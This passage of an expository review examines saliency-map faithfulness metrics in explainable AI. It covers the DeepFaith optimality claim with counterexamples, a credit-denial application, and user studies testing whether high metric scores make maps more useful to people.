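They also argue, without relying on the table, that a saliency map is only a list of numbers, so it can be accurate only once it is read as making some claim. One person can read it as a prediction of how far the score will fall, another as a ranking, and a third as a selection of the few pixels that matter. The word "faithful" doesn't determine which reading is right, so the choice has to depend on what the map is for.

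The argument against rival concepts is the weakest part of the case. Their common form covers only metrics that compare the classifier's scores on different inputs, and it explicitly excludes procedures that alter the model, such as retraining. Someone who thinks a faithful map must reflect the network's internal calculation would therefore find no metric of that kind in the table. The shared standard of evidence results partly from how they chose the metrics. They do limit their conclusion to metrics of this type and accept that the three explanations can overlap. For example, the choice of baseline may be a question of purpose in one setting and a source of measurement error in another.

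### How a purpose can settle some of the choices

Shanklin and colleagues test their view on a case outside image classification. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which give each factor, such as credit history or missed payments, a share of the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant. The lender would report the factors with the largest shares.

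Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure ranks notices exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation would. The variant replaces random groups of factors with the reference applicant's values, then correlates the change in the score with the share of the notice's named factors that fall in each group. The reference applicant is the baseline, so the choice of baseline affects which reasons a rejected person receives.

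The notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and help the applicant see where it fell short. Both aims favour a reference applicant who only just qualified. The bank's procedure allows this, although its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor.

The purpose gives less guidance when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give each interacting factor 2 points, so a notice limited to two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's record of credit use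 contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem in general. If two factors are both bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero. One-pixel occlusion has the same problem with $\max(a, b)$. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open, and their method may often make choices visible without justifying all of them.

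The purpose of a saliency map can at least rule out some metrics. For finding a small crop that still gets the same classification, insertion is more suitable than deletion because it tests more directly whether the top-ranked pixels are enough on their own. Neither metric shows whether a map can be used to compare how much two regions contributed, because neither checks the sizes of the saliency values.

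### One map for ten metrics

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that a single map can be optimal under ten faithfulness metrics at once, including faithfulness correlation, infidelity, deletion and insertion, and that such a map could stand in for the missing ground truth. If this held in general, a user could aim for that map without first deciding what the map is for.

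Their argument assumes a map whose summed saliency correlates as highly as possible with the effects of removal, for every collection of pixel sets. When a collection has only two sets, the Pearson correlation is always 1 or −1, unless the summed saliency or the effect is the same for both, so the best map must rank the two sets by their effects. Since this holds for any two sets, removing the map's top pixels must have at least as large an effect as removing any other group of the same size. The map therefore has the best possible deletion curve, and similar steps cover the other metrics based on order.

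The weak point is the assumption that an optimal map exists. Guo and colleagues write that they establish this, but their proposition begins by supposing it. The classifier $4\max(a, b) + 2c$ has no optimal map. Removing $c$ alone lowers the score by 2 and removing $a$ alone lowers it by 0, so the map must give $c$ a higher value than $a$. Removing $a$ and $b$ together lowers the score by 4, while removing $b$ and $c$ lowers it by 2, so the values of $a$ and $b$ must have a higher sum than those of $b$ and $c$. The value of $a$ must then be higher than that of $c$, which contradicts the first requirement.

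Nor could a cleverer proof rescue the conclusion for this classifier, because no order of its pixels is best on both deletion and insertion.

The additive classifier $3a + 2b + c - 2d$ has no interactions, but it also fails if one measures effects by their absolute size, as Guo and colleagues suggest. Removing $a$ changes the score by 3, but removing $a$ and $d$ changes it by 1. Guo and colleagues' maps contain only values from 0 to 1, so adding $d$ to a set can never lower the sum of the set's map values.

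The assumption holds for an additive classifier in which no pixel lowers the class score. The true contributions, such as (3, 2, 1, 0) in the first example, then make the best map on every metric, and the metrics disagree only about imperfect maps. Guo and colleagues also replace infidelity's squared error with a correlation, so their version does not depend on scale.

Guo and colleagues train a neural network to produce saliency maps. They generate example maps with existing methods, discard near-duplicates and keep only maps that score well on all ten metrics. The network then learns to imitate these examples and to maximise the correlation between the summed saliency of a set of features and the effect of removing them. They report the highest overall faithfulness of any method they compared on 12 tasks with images, text and tables.

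That result doesn't depend on the theorem, since a method can have the best average without being the best on every metric. But the ten metrics in the evaluation were also used to select the training examples, and the training objective is a version of faithfulness correlation. High scores on these metrics are therefore weaker evidence than high scores on metrics not used in training.

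## Whether good scores mean a map is useful to people

Researchers can compute these metrics without anyone looking at a map. But people use saliency maps to work out what a classifier relies on, so researchers can also give people that task and check whether maps with better scores lead to more accurate answers.

### Picture or caption

Yeh and colleagues tried this with infidelity. They trained two classifiers on images with a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the photograph, and the other relied on the caption because the researchers had swapped the photograph for one of another class in 60 per cent of its data. Each classifier did well when given only the half it relied on, and no better than chance when given only the other half.

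Sixteen people each did eight tasks, one for each combination of the two classifiers and four saliency methods. In each task, they saw a saliency map, the classifier's prediction, and an image whose photograph and caption agreed. They had to infer whether the classifier relied on the photograph or the caption.

| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
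| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Lowest-infidelity map | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, which Yeh and colleagues take as support for the infidelity metric. But each method received only 32 answers, so scores of 0.47, 0.50 and 0.53 mean 15, 16 and 17 correct answers, about what guessing would produce. Only the last map, with 28 correct answers, clearly helped.

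That map had a large advantage because Yeh and colleagues computed it to minimise infidelity when the perturbation removes either the left or right half of the image. To reach zero infidelity, it only had to predict how much the class score drops when each half is removed, and participants could answer their question from those two numbers. Someone looking for an unknown bias doesn't know in advance which two regions to compare. Yeh and colleagues suggest that a caption detector could choose the regions in other images, but the user would still have to suspect the caption first.

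So the experiment supports the limited claim that people can use a map well if its metric measures what they want to know. This would apply to faithfulness correlation too. If the two halves are the only subsets, the correlation is 1 when the map gives the larger total to the half whose removal lowers the score more, and −1 when it gives that half the smaller total. A high correlation over randomly scattered pixels is not linked as directly to the participants' question.

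### Predicting what the classifier will do

A much larger set of experiments tested whether maps help people predict a classifier's behaviour. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the 723 who passed their screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, a saliency map for each image. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without maps. Showing maps at this stage could have given away the predicted class without teaching anyone how the classifier works.

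The utility score is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of a group that saw no maps, combined across the three rounds. A score of 1 means that the maps made no difference to accuracy. A control group saw maps that mark visually striking areas of the image, regardless of the classifier.

In the first of three scenarios, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which ResNet-50 often confuses. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the predictions shown were wrong, so participants couldn't succeed just by recognising the animal. An asterisk marks a method that was significantly better than no map.

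| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM raised average accuracy on the huskies and wolves from about 62 to 82 per cent, but no method helped on the foxes. The gradient tied for last among the six methods on the huskies and for first on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that different methods suit features of different sizes, since a snowy background is large, while the veins and edges of a leaf are small.

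The gradient and SmoothGrad rows offer some indirect evidence about max-sensitivity, because smoothing usually lowers it. SmoothGrad had higher utility than the gradient on the huskies and equal utility on the leaves. Smoothing also makes a map easier to look at, so the difference on the huskies may be unrelated to max-sensitivity.

Colin and colleagues then compared the methods' usefulness with their faithfulness, measured by deletion. They found no clear relation, or perhaps a weak negative one, and the least useful methods in the first two scenarios were among the best on deletion. They conclude that faithfulness metrics predict usefulness poorly, and add that focusing on them too much seems to make explanations less useful.

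The evidence for this is weaker than the number of participants suggests. The comparison has only 18 data points, one per method and scenario, and six of them come from the foxes, where no map helped. Within a single scenario, a correlation across six methods has to exceed 0.8 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. Deletion may also be the wrong measure. It can give maps good scores for scattering the removed pixels, as the good ranks of random maps on pixel flipping suggested, so some of the methods that did well on it may not have been especially faithful.

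The result is also not direct evidence about faithfulness correlation. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes these experiments, elsewhere ranks saliency methods by deletion, insertion and μFidelity, a form of faithfulness correlation. The thesis presents the experiments as a challenge to such metrics in general. That may be right, but a result about deletion isn't enough to establish this for μFidelity, because faithfulness metrics agree only weakly with each other.

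Colin and colleagues have another explanation for the failure on the foxes. A saliency map shows where the classifier's evidence is in the image, but not what that evidence is. If a classifier separates two species by the shape of their ears, an accurate map highlights the ears on both, and the viewer still doesn't know which shape belongs to which species. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions looked between the two classes in each pair. Maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike, and for the foxes the similarity was high with every method. Three pairs of classes are too few to confirm the explanation, but if it is correct, a more faithful map of the foxes would not have helped either.

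### Estimating a classifier's accuracy

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME. The final sample was 168 graduates in information and communication technology, although the results tables list 166. Each person saw maps from only one method. In each of 12 rounds, they saw three photographs from one ImageNet class, each with its map, and estimated what percentage of that class ResNet-50 classifies correctly. They then judged which of six more photographs the network would get right.

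The study used seven metrics, but not faithfulness correlation or max-sensitivity. The closest were monotonicity and average sensitivity. Monotonicity correlates saliency values with the class probability as pixels are inserted. Average sensitivity gave almost the same ranking of methods as max-sensitivity in Stassin and colleagues' ImageNet tests. Entropy and sparseness measure how concentrated a map is, and the energy pointing game measures how much of the map falls inside boxes people drew around the object. The first two rows of the table give the participants' results.

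| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated accuracy, percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.91 | 1.67 | 0.90 |
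| Entropy (lower is better) | 10.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Sparseness (the study treats lower as better) | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Energy pointing game (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics, but the participants with Grad-CAM maps estimated accuracy best. Their lead was only two or three percentage points, and on single photographs they were not significantly better than the Guided Backpropagation group. The three groups reported similar trust and satisfaction. Every group had maps, so the study can't show whether any of the methods helped.

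Presentation may explain part of Grad-CAM's lead. Kares and colleagues laid its maps over a clearly visible photograph, while the Guided Backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them. To reduce this difference, they showed every group the original image above the map.

Whether Guided Backpropagation is the best method mathematically also depends on which metrics are counted, because it was the worst of the three methods on the other metrics (insertion, average sensitivity and sparseness). The sparseness result may be reversed, because the usual formula, a Gini index, rises as a map becomes more concentrated, which would fit the entropy scores.

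Kares and colleagues also checked whether people made better estimates for the classes whose maps had better scores. Lower deletion areas went with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME. But for Grad-CAM and LIME, people made better estimates when average sensitivity was higher, meaning the maps were less steady. Kares and colleagues suggest that sensitive maps let people see how a map reacts to tiny changes. This explanation is hard to accept because the participants never saw maps of slightly altered copies of the images.

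These associations deserve little weight in either direction. Each metric has only 12 values per method, one for each class, and the statistical model allows for differences between participants but not between classes. If people found some classes easier to judge for an unrelated reason, any metric that was higher for those classes would appear to matter.

### Whether usefulness is a fair test

One reply to these results is that faithfulness metrics were never meant to measure usefulness. Colin and colleagues note that a complete list of a network's parameters would be an entirely faithful explanation that no one could understand. Fel argues that people who base a critical decision on an explanation expect it to reflect how the model really decides, not just to agree with human judgement. On this view, if a faithful map fails to help people in an experiment, the problem may be the display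 or the task, and the metric still measures faithfulness correctly.

In a case from Fel's thesis, a network had learned to recognise French railway signals, and Fel scored seven saliency methods by deletion and insertion to decide which to trust most. For red, yellow and violet signals, the maps highlighted the lights. For white signals, they highlighted other places, even when the network classified the signal correctly. In such a case, good faithfulness scores are a reason to investigate the network instead of dismissing the maps as faulty. But the scores didn't make the maps easier to interpret, and Fel could not tell from the maps what the network was using to recognise white signals.

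Critics can answer that a metric that predicts no practical benefit needs another justification, and that calling it a measure of faithfulness isn't enough when such metrics give conflicting results about which maps are faithful. Kares and colleagues tentatively suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most. But its maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights, so an auditor who chose it for its scores could get maps that reveal little about what the network has learned. The defence of faithfulness as a goal is sound, but it doesn't justify every metric called a measure of faithfulness.

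The more promising reason to use a metric is that it could screen out maps that would mislead people. The control maps in Colin and colleagues' experiments did not depend on the classifier and gave no significant benefit in any scenario, so a map does seem to need some connection to the classifier to be useful. But a faithfulness metric might not have rejected these control maps, since maps without any information about the classifier sometimes score well. None of these experiments directly tested whether people make more mistakes with maps that have low faithfulness correlation than with equally readable, higher-scoring maps of the same image.
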